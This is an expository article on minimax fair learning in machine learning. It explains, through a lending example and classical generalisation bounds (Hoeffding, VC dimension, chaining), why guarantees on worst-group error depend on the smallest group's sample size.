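# How well group error rates generalise in fair learning, and why the smallest group limits worst-group guarantees

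## Group error, worst-group error and the samples they come from

A classifier is a rule that gives every case a label, such as "will repay" or "will default" for a loan applicant. Machine-learning programs find such rules by fitting them to a sample of past cases. Fair learning studies how well these rules serve different groups in a population, usually demographic ones. One of its simplest measures is the group error, the share of a group's members whom the classifier labels wrongly. Minimax fair learning aims for a classifier whose highest group error is as low as possible. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro proposed this aim for classification in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020).

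A developer can measure group errors only in the sample. The classifier will later be used mostly on people outside the sample, and it may do worse on them. The difference is usually small for a group with many members in the sample, but it can be large for a group with few. A worst-group guarantee has to hold for every group, so its strength depends on the group that the sample provides the least information about.

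### A lender with three groups

Suppose a lender has records of 105,200 past applicants and knows, for every one of them, the right prediction. The applicants fall into three groups of very different sizes, and the lender's classifier makes these mistakes:

| Group | Applicants | Mistakes | Group error | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 8,000 | 8% | 7.60 points |
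| B | 5,000 | 600 | 12% | 0.57 points |
| C | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.07 points |
| All | 105,200 | 8,670 | | 8.24% |

The overall error is close to group A's because it is an average weighted by each group's share of the sample. Group C's share is 0.19 per cent. The overall error would be 8.37 per cent if the classifier got all 200 members of C wrong, and 8.17 per cent if it got them all right. Someone who sees only the overall error can barely tell these cases apart. The 35 per cent is a conditional error, averaged over C's members only. Multiplying it by C's share gives the weighted error of 0.07 percentage points. "Group error" always means the conditional error.

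Group sizes like these are common in lending. According to Greenlining's *2025 HMDA Report* (2025), California's fifteen largest home lenders made 139,530 home purchase loans in 2024, of which 3,775 went to Black borrowers and 297 to Native American borrowers. In *Challenging the Model Minority Myth*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, counted 2,355,666 such loans to non-Hispanic White borrowers and 631 to Samoan borrowers across the United States in 2020. Combining groups can also hide differences between them. In the same CFPB analysis, lenders denied 10 per cent of applications from Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as a whole, but 6 per cent of those from Japanese applicants and 13 to 15 per cent of those from Vietnamese, Native Hawaiian, Guamanian and Samoan applicants.

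An overall measure can also barely change while predictions for particular groups improve. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used data on about 80,000 personal loans to train two models of default risk, one with information on race and gender and one without. The chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random repayer was 0.667 with that information and 0.665 without it. The model without it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women, while the other model's estimates matched observed defaults in every group. The researchers had to infer borrowers' groups because US law bars lenders from recording race for loans other than mortgages. The lender in the example has an easier task because it knows everyone's group.

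The usual advice is to report the worst group's result next to the average. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which deals with computer-generated survey respondents, gives this advice but cautions that a subgroup of thirty human respondents cannot support a strong claim in either direction. Group C's 35 per cent is also an estimate, based on 200 members.

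### The minimax objective

Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of classifiers from which the learning algorithm chooses, and let n_i be the number of examples from group i in a sample of n. For a classifier h in H, two quantities matter:

- the empirical group error, ε_i(h) = (mistakes of h on group i's examples) / n_i;
- the true group error, ε′_i(h) = the probability that h is wrong about a person drawn at random from group i.

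Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, define the same pair for any measure of loss; error is the case in which a mistake costs one and a correct prediction nothing. The minimax objective on the sample is then

min over h in H of ( max over i of ε_i(h) ).

The minimax objective takes each classifier's highest group error and selects the classifier for which that error is lowest. Suppose H also contains a classifier with errors of 9, 13 and 22 per cent on the lender's groups A, B and C. Ordinary training, which minimises overall error, would keep the original classifier because the alternative's overall error is higher, at 9.2 per cent. The minimax objective would select the alternative because its worst-group error is 22 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the original. The alternative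 makes 26 fewer mistakes in group C but 1,050 more in A and B, and the mathematics does not settle whether a lender should accept such a large increase.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, identify minimising worst-group error with the Rawlsian solution in bargaining theory, which gives priority to whoever is worst off, and they object to it. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so equal error rates need not mean that groups are served equally well. A group with very noisy outcomes can have the highest error under every classifier in H, even one that does as well as possible for that group. Han and colleagues propose comparing groups by the fraction of the achievable improvement over a crude baseline that each receives. In their example, which predicts the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age, non-white workers had about ten times as much to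 gain as white workers. A rule that minimised the largest absolute shortfall from each group's own best model gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement and left white workers worse off than the baseline. Their criterion gave both groups 57 per cent. This is a reasonable objection to the choice of objective, but the sampling problem remains because the fractions are calculated from group errors, which still have to be estimated.

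*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) allows randomised models, in which the lender draws a classifier afresh for each prediction from a fixed probability distribution over H. The error of such a model on a group is the average of its classifiers' errors there, weighted by their probabilities. Mixing classifiers can lower the highest group error. If one classifier errs on 10 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, and another does the reverse, each has a highest group error of 30 per cent, while an even mixture has an error of 20 per cent on both groups. But two applicants with identical files can receive different answers. A developer can avoid this by having the classifiers vote, weighted by their probabilities, but the vote's error on a group is not simply the average of the classifiers' errors. As Bastian and colleagues recall, the vote can err up to twice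 as often as the randomised model.

With three or more groups, several models may share the lowest maximum group error but differ widely in their errors on the other groups. Diana and colleagues break the tie by overall error. A companion paper, *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021), instead minimises the second-highest group error among the minimax models, then the third-highest, and so on. This procedure is very sensitive to small estimation errors. In the paper's example, one classifier has errors of 50, 50 and 0 per cent on three groups, and another has errors of slightly more than 50, 0 and 50 per cent. Only the first is minimax. If the developer slightly overestimates the minimax error, an even mixture of the two, with errors of just over 50, 25 and 25 per cent, becomes admissible. The procedure selects the mixture because its second-highest error is lower,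 and the third-highest error rises from 0 to 25 per cent.

Many fairness methods aim instead for equal error rates, which can reduce accuracy for some groups without improving it for others. If no model can get the error rate for the lender's group C below 22 per cent, equality requires a rate of at least 22 per cent for every group. Raising A and B to 22 per cent adds 13,450 mistakes to those of the minimax classifier and removes none in C. In general, when all groups share one error rate, that rate is the model's highest group error. The minimax model's highest group error cannot exceed it, so no group does worse under the minimax model. Diana and colleagues found a more severe case in COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida. Their minimax model had a highest group error of about 0.325, while an equal-error method put every group between 0.38 and 0.39, so even the worst-off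 group had a higher error. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) gives similar examples for methods that add a fairness penalty to the training objective, in which some other model is better for at least one group and worse for none. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call such losses "levelling down" and argue that developers can rarely justify them, least of all in medicine, where accuracy has value in itself. Unequal error rates also do not prove that a model is bad. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model for every group will generally perform unequally across groups, because their data differ.

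### Why errors in the training sample are too low

The COMPAS figures are errors on the same records that trained the models. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) uses the standard term for such a figure, "apparent error", and *Excess Optimism* (2016) describes its downward bias as "a central principle in statistics". A classifier's error in a sample differs from its true error by chance. If the developer fixed the classifier before seeing the sample, these differences average to zero. A learning algorithm, however, searches H for a classifier with few mistakes in the sample, so it tends to pick one whose sample error is below its true error. The same bias arises on fresh data if the developer uses them to choose between models. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) notes that the lowest test error among many models is, on average, lower than the true error of the model that achieved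 it.

Choosing the classifier with the lowest sample error understates its true error more in small groups. Suppose 1,000 classifiers make unrelated mistakes and each has a true error of exactly 30 per cent in every group. The one that does best on the 200 members of group C will make about 40 mistakes there, an apparent error of 20 per cent. The one that does best on the 100,000 members of group A will show an error of about 29.5 per cent. Real classifiers in a class resemble one another, which reduces the gap between apparent and true error. A more flexible class allows a larger gap, and the theory measures flexibility by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Minimax training can aggravate the problem, because when C has the highest error, the algorithm chooses a classifier largely from C's 200 examples.

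The maximum over groups has an effect of its own, in the opposite direction. For a classifier fixed in advance, the highest of several empirical errors is on average at least as high as the highest true error, because bad luck in any one group can raise the maximum and good luck in one group cannot pull it below the others. So the highest group error in a sample may be too high as well as too low, and it makes sense to measure the discrepancy as an absolute difference. Two such differences are needed:

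- the generalisation gap of h on group i, |ε_i(h) − ε′_i(h)|;
- the minimax gap of h, |max over i of ε_i(h) − max over i of ε′_i(h)|.

The group with the highest error in the sample may not be the group with the highest true error. Suppose a classifier has errors of 10, 13 and 12 per cent on groups A, B and C in the sample, and true errors of 10.1, 13.5 and 20 per cent. B has the highest sample error and C the highest true error, so the minimax gap is 20 − 13 = 7 points. This differs from every group's generalisation gap, which is 0.1 points for A, 0.5 for B and 8 for C.

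The central question is how far the highest group error in the sample can be from the highest true group error, a difference called the minimax gap.

### How people enter the sample

Any answer depends on how the sample was drawn. If the lender's 105,200 applicants are independent draws from the whole population, the total n is fixed but the group sizes n_i are random. The group mass p_i is the share of the population that belongs to group i, and n_i has a binomial distribution with mean n·p_i. For group C, which makes up 0.19 per cent of the population, the expected count is 200 and the standard deviation is about 14, or 7 per cent of the count. For group A the standard deviation is about 70, less than a tenth of one per cent of the count. In a sample a hundredth as large, the expected count for C is 2, and there is a 13.5 per cent chance that the sample contains nobody from C, which would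 leave C's empirical group error undefined.

Random group sample sizes do little harm to the analysis, because the size of a group's sample carries no information about its contents. Shin (2026), in *Asymptotic theory for multiple samples with flexible random membership*, proves this in a general setting. If we go through the draws in order and keep only the members of group C, each one kept is a fresh draw from C, independent of the earlier ones, of the final number kept, and of the draws from other groups. Once membership is fixed, the sample from the whole population therefore splits into independent samples, one from each group. The result also covers samples in which researchers set a quota for each group in advance or keep recruiting until every group reaches a minimum. A similar result holds for finite populations in survey statistics. In *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine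 Learning for Survey Data* (2026), each person enters the survey independently with the same probability. Given the group counts, every selection of people with those counts is equally likely, so the sample within each group is a simple random sample.

All this assumes that the sampled members of a group are representative of the group. Lending data often violate this assumption because a lender normally learns whether someone repays only after granting the loan, so the people it turned down are missing from the data. Pfohl and colleagues warn that under such selection, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the selection works. Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the empirical error would converge to the true error for approved applicants, which may differ from the error for all applicants.

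If the assumption holds and the lender fixed the classifier beforehand, estimating its error on group C is like polling 200 people. The 105,000 records from A and B add no information about that error unless we assume that the groups resemble each other. The analysis is more complicated if the classifier was trained on the same 200 people, because their records then influenced which classifier was chosen.

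## Error bounds for a whole class of classifiers (1971 to 1994)

The sample error of a classifier fixed in advance has a margin of error, like a poll result. Between 1971 and 1994, mathematicians worked out how much wider the margin must be to cover every classifier in H at once, including whichever one a learning algorithm selects. Their theorems don't divide the sample into groups, so ε(h) now stands for the error of h in a sample of n independent draws from one population, and ε′(h) for its true error in that population.

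### One classifier fixed in advance

For a single classifier, the margin follows from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If the developer fixes h before drawing the sample, then for any t > 0

P( |ε(h) − ε′(h)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Let δ be the probability of failure that the developer is willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap of h is at most

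sqrt( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 200 people and δ = 0.05, the margin is 9.6 percentage points. For 20,000 people it is 0.96 points, so a hundred times as much data makes the margin ten times narrower. The pollster's usual formula would give about 6.6 points for an observed error of 35 per cent in 200 people. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds at every sample size and for every true error, including 50 per cent, where the number of mistakes varies most from sample to sample. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until Michel Talagrand supplied some missing factors in 1995.

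### Why the margin fails after a search

The probability in Hoeffding's inequality is taken over random draws of the sample. Every classifier has some unlucky samples, on which its sample error differs from its true error by more than the margin. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi's *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* points out that these samples differ from one classifier to another. Any given sample may therefore be unlucky for some classifiers in H, and an algorithm that searches for a low sample error tends to find those classifiers. The best of the thousand classifiers described earlier had a gap of about 10 points on 200 people, which exceeds the 9.6-point margin, although the chance of so large a gap was well below 5 per cent for each individual classifier.

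The gap between sample error and true error can be largest when H contains every possible classifier. For any sample, H then includes a rule that repeats the recorded outcome for each of the 200 sampled files and gives the wrong answer for all others. Its sample error is zero, and its true error is 100 per cent if no future applicant has exactly the same file as someone in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for this rule, because if the developer had fixed it before drawing the sample, it would almost certainly have done badly on the sample.

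No algorithm avoids the problem while H is unrestricted. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves this in a "no-free-lunch" theorem. If a population is spread evenly over 2n types of applicant, a sample of n people contains at most half of the types. If every way of labelling the types is possible, the sample gives no information about the labels of the rest. Averaged over all the labellings, any algorithm gets half of the unseen types wrong, so its average true error is at least 25 per cent. It follows that for every algorithm there is a population in which some rule makes no errors, but the algorithm's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A developer therefore has to restrict H in advance, using prior knowledge about the problem.

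### A finite class

If H is finite, a simple device called the union bound is enough. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Applying this to the events "the gap of h exceeds t", one for each h in H, gives

P( some h in H has a gap above t ) ≤ 2 |H| exp(−2nt²),

where |H| is the number of classifiers in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every classifier in H has a gap of at most

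sqrt( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

The guarantee covers every classifier in the class, so it holds however the algorithm chose among them. With 200 people, the margin grows from 9.6 points for one classifier to 16.3 for 1,000 and 20.9 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

The developer may also divide δ unequally among the classifiers. If each classifier h has a weight p(h), and the weights sum to one, then ln(1/p(h)) replaces ln|H| in the margin for h. Suppose the lender gives half the weight to one of the 1,000 classifiers and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. The margin is then 10.5 points for the first classifier and 16.8 points for each of the others. Bousquet and colleagues stress that the developer must set the weights before seeing the data. Otherwise the developer could give all the weight to the classifier that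 the algorithm later selects, which would repeat the original mistake.

A uniform guarantee also shows that training works. Let ĥ be the classifier with the lowest sample error and h* the one with the lowest true error. If every gap in H is at most t, then

ε′(ĥ) ≤ ε(ĥ) + t ≤ ε(h*) + t ≤ ε′(h*) + 2t.

The middle step holds because no classifier in the class has a lower sample error than ĥ. The true error of ĥ is therefore at most 2t above the lowest true error in the class.

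### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Most classes used in practice are infinite. Suppose the lender records each applicant's income and debt, plots them as a point in the plane, and approves everyone on one side of a straight line. There are infinitely many lines, so ln|H| is infinite and the union bound gives no guarantee. But turning a line slightly usually changes nobody's label in the sample. On any n points, the lines produce only finitely many different labellings.

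The growth function of H, written m(n), is the largest number of different ways classifiers in H can label n points. It never exceeds 2ⁿ, the total number of possible labellings. A class "shatters" a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. Three points that do not lie on one line have eight labellings, and a line can produce all of them. In two labellings all the points have the same label, so the line can pass to one side of the triangle they form. In the other six, one point differs from the other two, and a line can cut off that corner. For any four points, some labelling is impossible. If they form a four-sided figure with no corner pointing inwards, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because the two diagonals cross.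 If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from all three. If three or more of the points lie on one line, no line can separate a middle point from its neighbours on both sides.

The same reasoning in higher dimensions gives a linear rule with k features a VC dimension of k + 1. For linear rules, the dimension therefore grows with the number of adjustable parameters, but other classes can have an infinite VC dimension with only one parameter. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives the example of sine curves with an adjustable frequency, which label a point by whether the curve is positive or negative there.

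The VC dimension matters because it controls the growth function at every sample size. According to the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d satisfies

m(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. Up to d points the number of labellings can double with each new point, but beyond d it grows only like a power of n. For lines and 200 points the sum is 1,333,501, while the number of all labellings has 61 digits.

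The proof removes one of the n points and uses induction. Some labellings of the remaining n − 1 points extend to the removed point in only one way, and others extend in both ways. The number of labellings on n points is therefore the number of distinct labellings on n − 1 points plus the number that extend both ways. The distinct labellings come from a class of dimension at most d. Those that extend both ways form a class of dimension at most d − 1, because if they shattered a set of d points, H would shatter that set together with the removed point. Applying the lemma to both counts and adding the bounds gives the sum for n points.

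### The ghost sample

In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned these counts into an error bound. They had drafted the results in July 1966 and announced them in 1968. Their results apply to events in general, including a classifier's mistakes. The paper also contains an earlier form of the lemma, with a growth function of at most n^(d+1) + 1. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published the sharper exponent in 1972.

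The developer cannot simply replace |H| with the growth function m(n) in the union bound, because m(n) counts labellings of the sample, and the gap also involves the true error. Two classifiers that agree on all 200 people in the sample can have very different true errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis removed the true error from the problem by imagining a second sample of n people, which nobody has to collect. Later authors call it a ghost sample. The proof has three steps.

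1. Suppose some classifier in H has a gap above t on the real sample. The ghost sample is independent of the real one, so for that classifier it is an ordinary poll. If nt² ≥ 2, the classifier's error on the ghost sample is within t/2 of its true error with probability at least one half. In that case its errors on the two samples differ by at least t/2. The probability of a gap above t somewhere in H is therefore at most twice the probability that some classifier's errors on the two samples differ by at least t/2.
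2. The new event depends only on what the classifiers do on 2n points. There are at most m(2n) different patterns of mistakes on those points, so a union bound over the patterns works even if H is infinite.
3. All 2n people are independent draws from the same population, so it makes no difference which of them belong to the real sample. Hold the 2n people and one pattern of mistakes fixed, and reassign the people to the two samples at random. The mistakes will usually divide almost evenly. The chance that the two error rates differ by t/2 or more is at most 2 exp(−nt²/8).

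Bousquet and colleagues call the first step, which replaces the true error with the error on a ghost sample, symmetrisation. For the third step, in one version of the proof, they pair each real person with a ghost and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether the two change places. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the coin tosses. Multiplying the factors from the three steps gives

P( some h in H has a gap above t ) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−nt²/8).

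### The explicit bound

Replacing m(2n) by the Sauer-Shelah limit (2en/d)^d and solving for t gives the standard form of the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H has a generalisation gap of at most

**sqrt( (8/n) · ( d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ) ).**

This requires 2n ≥ d. The other condition, nt² ≥ 2, always holds because 8 ln(4/δ) is above 2. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives the same expression, and Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, credits it to the 1971 paper and a 1982 book by Vapnik. Both sources state the bound only for true errors above the sample error, but they derive it from the inequality for the absolute difference. Bousquet and colleagues bound only one direction and use ln(2/δ) in place of ln(4/δ). The bound also holds within a single group, with the group's sample size in place of n.

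For δ = 0.05, the margins in percentage points are as follows:

| Sample size n | One fixed classifier (Hoeffding) | All lines, 2 features (d = 3) | All linear rules, 20 features (d = 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 | 94 | over 100 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 46 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 16 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

With 200 examples, the bound is no better than the trivial limit of 100 points on the gap, even for lines in the plane. For simple classes, it becomes useful with tens of thousands of examples or more. The bound is mainly valuable for showing how the gap depends on n and d.

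### Removing the logarithm

The factor ln(2en/d) comes from a wasteful step. The union bound charges separately for every pattern of mistakes, even when two patterns differ on a single person and therefore have almost the same gap. A technique called chaining avoids much of this waste. It first picks a few classifiers such that every other classifier in H roughly agrees with one of them on the sample, then a larger set that gives closer agreement, and so on, and it links each classifier to its nearest neighbour in every set. There are many links between the fine sets, but each one joins classifiers that disagree on very few people, so the difference between their gaps is small. Adding up the links gives a bound of the form

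C · sqrt( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

with a constant C that does not depend on H or the population. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits the removal of the logarithm to chaining bounds that Talagrand published in 1994. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, does the same. "Agnostic" learning means trying to do nearly as well as the best classifier in H without assuming that this classifier is any good.

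In practice the older bound is often better, because C can be large. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, track the constants in one chaining argument. With their figures, the largest amount by which sample error understates true error for any classifier in H is on average at most 60 · sqrt(d/n). For lines and 10,000 examples, that is 104 percentage points, compared with 16 from the older bound. Ignoring δ, the chained bound with these constants would be smaller than the older one only when n/d exceeded 10^194.

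### The lower bound

Without assumptions about the population, nobody can improve the sqrt(d/n) bound by more than a constant factor. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives a theorem that Mohri attributes to Anthony and Bartlett (1999). For any class H of VC dimension d > 1 and any learning algorithm, there is a population in which, with probability at least 1/64, the algorithm's true error exceeds that of the best classifier in H by more than sqrt(d/(320n)).

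The hard population consists of d equally common types of applicant that H shatters. Within each type, repayment is almost a coin toss, with a small bias α towards one outcome. The best classifier predicts the likelier outcome for every type, so the algorithm has to learn the direction of each type's bias from about n/d examples. Detecting a bias of α takes on the order of 1/α² examples. If α is about sqrt(d/n), the algorithm gets the direction wrong for a sizeable fraction of the types. Each mistake raises its error on that type by α.

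This theorem concerns the error of the chosen classifier, but it also limits how fast the gap can shrink. The classifier with the lowest sample error has a true error that exceeds the best in H by at most twice the largest gap in H. If all gaps shrank faster than sqrt(d/n) in every population, choosing by sample error would beat the lower bound, which is impossible. The upper and lower bounds change with d and n at the same rate but differ greatly in size. For lines and 10,000 examples, the lower bound on the excess error is 0.1 points, while the explicit formula allows 33 points, more than 300 times as much.

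### When errors are close to zero

The hard population depends on noisy outcomes. If some classifier in H is perfect, a case called "realisable", learning is much faster. A classifier with a true error above t avoids every mistake on n people with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is below exp(−nt). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in a finite H that makes no mistakes in the sample has a true error of at most

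( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

This bound has no square root, so doubling the data halves the margin. For 1,000 classifiers and 200 people, the margin is 5.0 points, compared with 16.3 for the bound with a square root.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show the same effect in an infinite class. Suppose everyone with an income above some unknown threshold repays and nobody else does. The lender picks any threshold that fits a sample of n people. The error of the chosen threshold can exceed t only if the sample contains nobody from the share t of the population just above the true threshold, or nobody from the share t just below it. Each of these has probability at most exp(−nt), so the error is at most ln(2/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For 200 people and δ = 0.05, this bound is 1.8 percentage points.

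The rate of 1/n does not extend to every classifier in H merely because one of them is perfect. By a theorem that Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, derive from earlier work, the gap of each h is, up to a constant, at most

sqrt( ε′(h) · (d ln(1/ε′(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + ( d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

When the true error ε′(h) is zero, the slow, square-root term vanishes and leaves only the fast term. When the true error is 30 per cent, the slow term dominates in large samples, however low the errors of other classifiers in H. The bound depends on the true error because the number of mistakes varies less when mistakes are rare, which Hoeffding's inequality does not reflect. Minimax learning minimises the highest group error, so the slow rate usually applies.

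Work on the cases in between continued long after 1994. Hanneke and colleagues proved that choosing by sample error is slightly worse than the best possible method when the lowest true error in H, call it L*, is small but not zero. In August 2026 Mathiasen and colleagues constructed an algorithm whose excess error is at most a constant times

sqrt( L* · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n,

which matches the lower bound for every value of L*. The constant in their theorem is 700 million. Even with L* = 0 and d = 3, at δ = 0.05 the guarantee falls below 100 per cent only after about 4.2 billion examples. These algorithms may output classifiers from outside H, and their guarantees do not narrow the gap for the classifiers inside it.

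### The price of assuming nothing about the population

The explicit bound is distribution-free. Such bounds do not depend on any property of the population (Sutherland, 2025, *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*). A lender can calculate the margin from n, d and δ before collecting any data, and the margin remains valid even if incomes have a strange distribution or repayment is hard to predict. The examples only need to be independent draws from the population in which the lender will use the classifier.

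The distribution-free bound needs a margin wide enough for the worst population. Real applicants rarely come in d equally common types with almost random outcomes, so the bound is loose for most populations. Suppose only ten different files occur. Even the class of all classifiers then has just 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinct members on these files, and the bound for finite classes gives a margin of 16.3 points with 200 people. The distribution-free bound gives no guarantee, because the VC dimension of that class over all conceivable files is infinite.

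Vapnik and Chervonenkis were aware of this, and the second half of their paper replaces the growth function, which is a maximum over all samples, with an average. They took the logarithm of the number of labellings on each sample and averaged it over samples from the actual population. They proved that sample errors converge to true errors uniformly over the class exactly when this average, divided by n, tends to zero. In the example with ten files, the average never exceeds ln 1,024, so convergence is assured. But a lender seldom knows the population well enough to calculate the average.

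A later method estimates the flexibility of H from the sample itself. The developer replaces the recorded outcomes with coin tosses, finds the lowest error that any classifier in H achieves on them, and averages this figure over many rounds of tosses. Call the average e. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier's true error exceeds its sample error by more than

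(1 − 2e) + 3 · sqrt( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

If the best line in the plane got 49 per cent of the coin tosses wrong on 10,000 people, the margin would be 6.1 points, compared with 16 points from the explicit formula. The calculation can be slow because finding the lowest error is computationally hard for some classes. If H can fit the coin tosses perfectly, as large neural networks often can, e is zero and the margin is above 100 points.

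## Group size enters the guarantees of fair learning (2017 and 2018)

The theorems of 1971 to 1994 treat a sample as a whole. Fairness criteria compare groups within it, so a proof that a classifier will stay fair outside the sample must show how well the sample represents each group. Researchers took two approaches to this in 2017 and 2018. Some bounded a classifier's behaviour within each group, and their guarantees depend on how many of that group's members are in the sample. Others multiplied each group's rate by its group mass, which is the group's share of the population. Their guarantees depend only on the total sample size, but provide little information about small groups.

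### Equalised odds and the rarest cell

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) studied equalised odds, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro had proposed a year earlier. For two groups of loan applicants, it requires a lender to approve the same share of each group among those who would repay, and the same share of each group among those who would default. Overall approval rates may still differ if one group repays more often. The criterion divides the sample into four cells, one for each combination of group and outcome.

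Requiring exactly equal approval rates among repayers in a sample is too strict. If the sample contains two repayers from one group and three from the other, the lender can approve none, half or all of the first group, and none, a third, two thirds or all of the second. The rates match only if the lender approves all five or none. Woodworth and colleagues therefore allowed the rates to differ by up to a tolerance t.

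They applied the tolerance, t, to conditional rates within each cell. They rejected joint probabilities, which are shares of the whole population, because a small cell can barely affect them. With joint probabilities, the lender could refuse everyone in a cell that makes up only t/10 of the population and still be within the tolerance.

The price of using conditional rates is that the size of the rarest cell determines how much data the lender needs. Let q be the share of the population in that cell. To tell a classifier that satisfies equalised odds from one that violates it by at least t, with probability of error at most δ, it is enough to have

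n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (t²q).

With t at 10 points and δ = 0.05, the formula requires an expected 10,300 people in the rarest cell. Suppose the lender compares group C with everyone else, and 60 of C's 200 sampled members would default. These 60 are 0.057 per cent of the sample, so the formula requires about 18 million records. The constants are loose, but any bound of this form depends on the 60 defaulters, not all 200 members of C.

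Once we fix who belongs to which cell, Hoeffding's inequality applies within each cell, with the cell's count in place of n. That count falls below half its expected value, nq, with probability at most exp(−nq/8), which is less than 0.06 per cent when the expected count is 60. The margin for a fixed classifier is therefore of the order of sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(nq)).

Because training searches through H, it may find a classifier whose error rates are equal across groups in the sample only by luck. Woodworth and colleagues therefore split the sample in half. Their algorithm trains a classifier on one half under an approximate fairness constraint, then uses the other half to correct it by randomly changing some of its predictions. The correction has only four adjustable probabilities, one for each combination of group and original prediction, so it is unlikely to overfit much.

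Their theorem compares the final model with any classifier in H that satisfies equalised odds exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constant factors,

- the model's overall error is higher by at most sqrt((d + ln(1/δ))/(nq));
- its rates differ between the groups by at most sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(nq)).

The fairness bound does not contain the VC dimension d because of the second half of the sample. The overall error is an average over everyone, but its bound still contains q because removing a difference of t between the groups' rates can raise the overall error by as much as t. After the first step, that difference may be of the order of sqrt(d/(nq)).

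Woodworth and colleagues call the dependence on the rarest cell "unavoidable" for their definition, because the sample rates in a cell are unreliable without enough examples from it. They also see a benefit, because a developer who has to meet such a criterion has a reason to collect data on minorities.

### The same dependence for other fairness criteria

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) extended the analysis to a large family of criteria. The family contains every criterion that consists of linear inequalities between averages over parts of the population, provided the classifier's predictions do not affect who belongs to which part. It includes equal group errors and demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Calibration is excluded because it depends on averages over the people who received a particular prediction.

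Their algorithm turns fair learning into a series of ordinary training problems. In each round it trains a classifier with a loss assigned to each prediction, then raises the penalties on the constraints violated most. The output is a model that picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. The algorithm divides the penalty on a group's approval rate by the group's share of the sample, then adds the result to the loss for each member's prediction. The same penalty therefore weighs 500 times as much on each member of the lender's group C as on each member of A, so a few unusual records from C can have a large influence on the model.

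For classes of finite VC dimension, the guarantee is that the model's overall error exceeds that of the best fair model by at most order 1/sqrt(n). The fairness constraint for group i may fail by order 1/sqrt(n_i) or, for equalised odds, by order one over the square root of the cell's count. The bound on overall error no longer depends on the rarest cell because Agarwal and colleagues allow a small violation of the constraint. Woodworth and colleagues remove that violation, which makes their bound on overall error depend on the rarest cell.

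The group's sample size also determines how strictly the algorithm can enforce a constraint during training. A model that is perfectly fair in the population will look somewhat unfair in a small sample, so the theorem requires some slack in every constraint. The slack has a term for the flexibility of H and two terms that do not depend on H. At δ = 0.05, those two terms alone come to 23.7 percentage points for group C's rate and 1.1 points for A's. The true violation may be up to twice the slack, so the constraint gives the members of C hardly any protection.

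Agarwal and colleagues did not follow this rule in their experiments, where they gave every group the same slack, between 0.1 and 10 points. They used four datasets of between 7,918 and 60,420 records and held out a quarter of each for testing. Almost all the methods they compared greatly reduced the disparities on the test data with little loss of accuracy. But most of the comparisons involved two large groups, such as men and women, so they are weak evidence about small groups.

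### Weighting each violation by group mass

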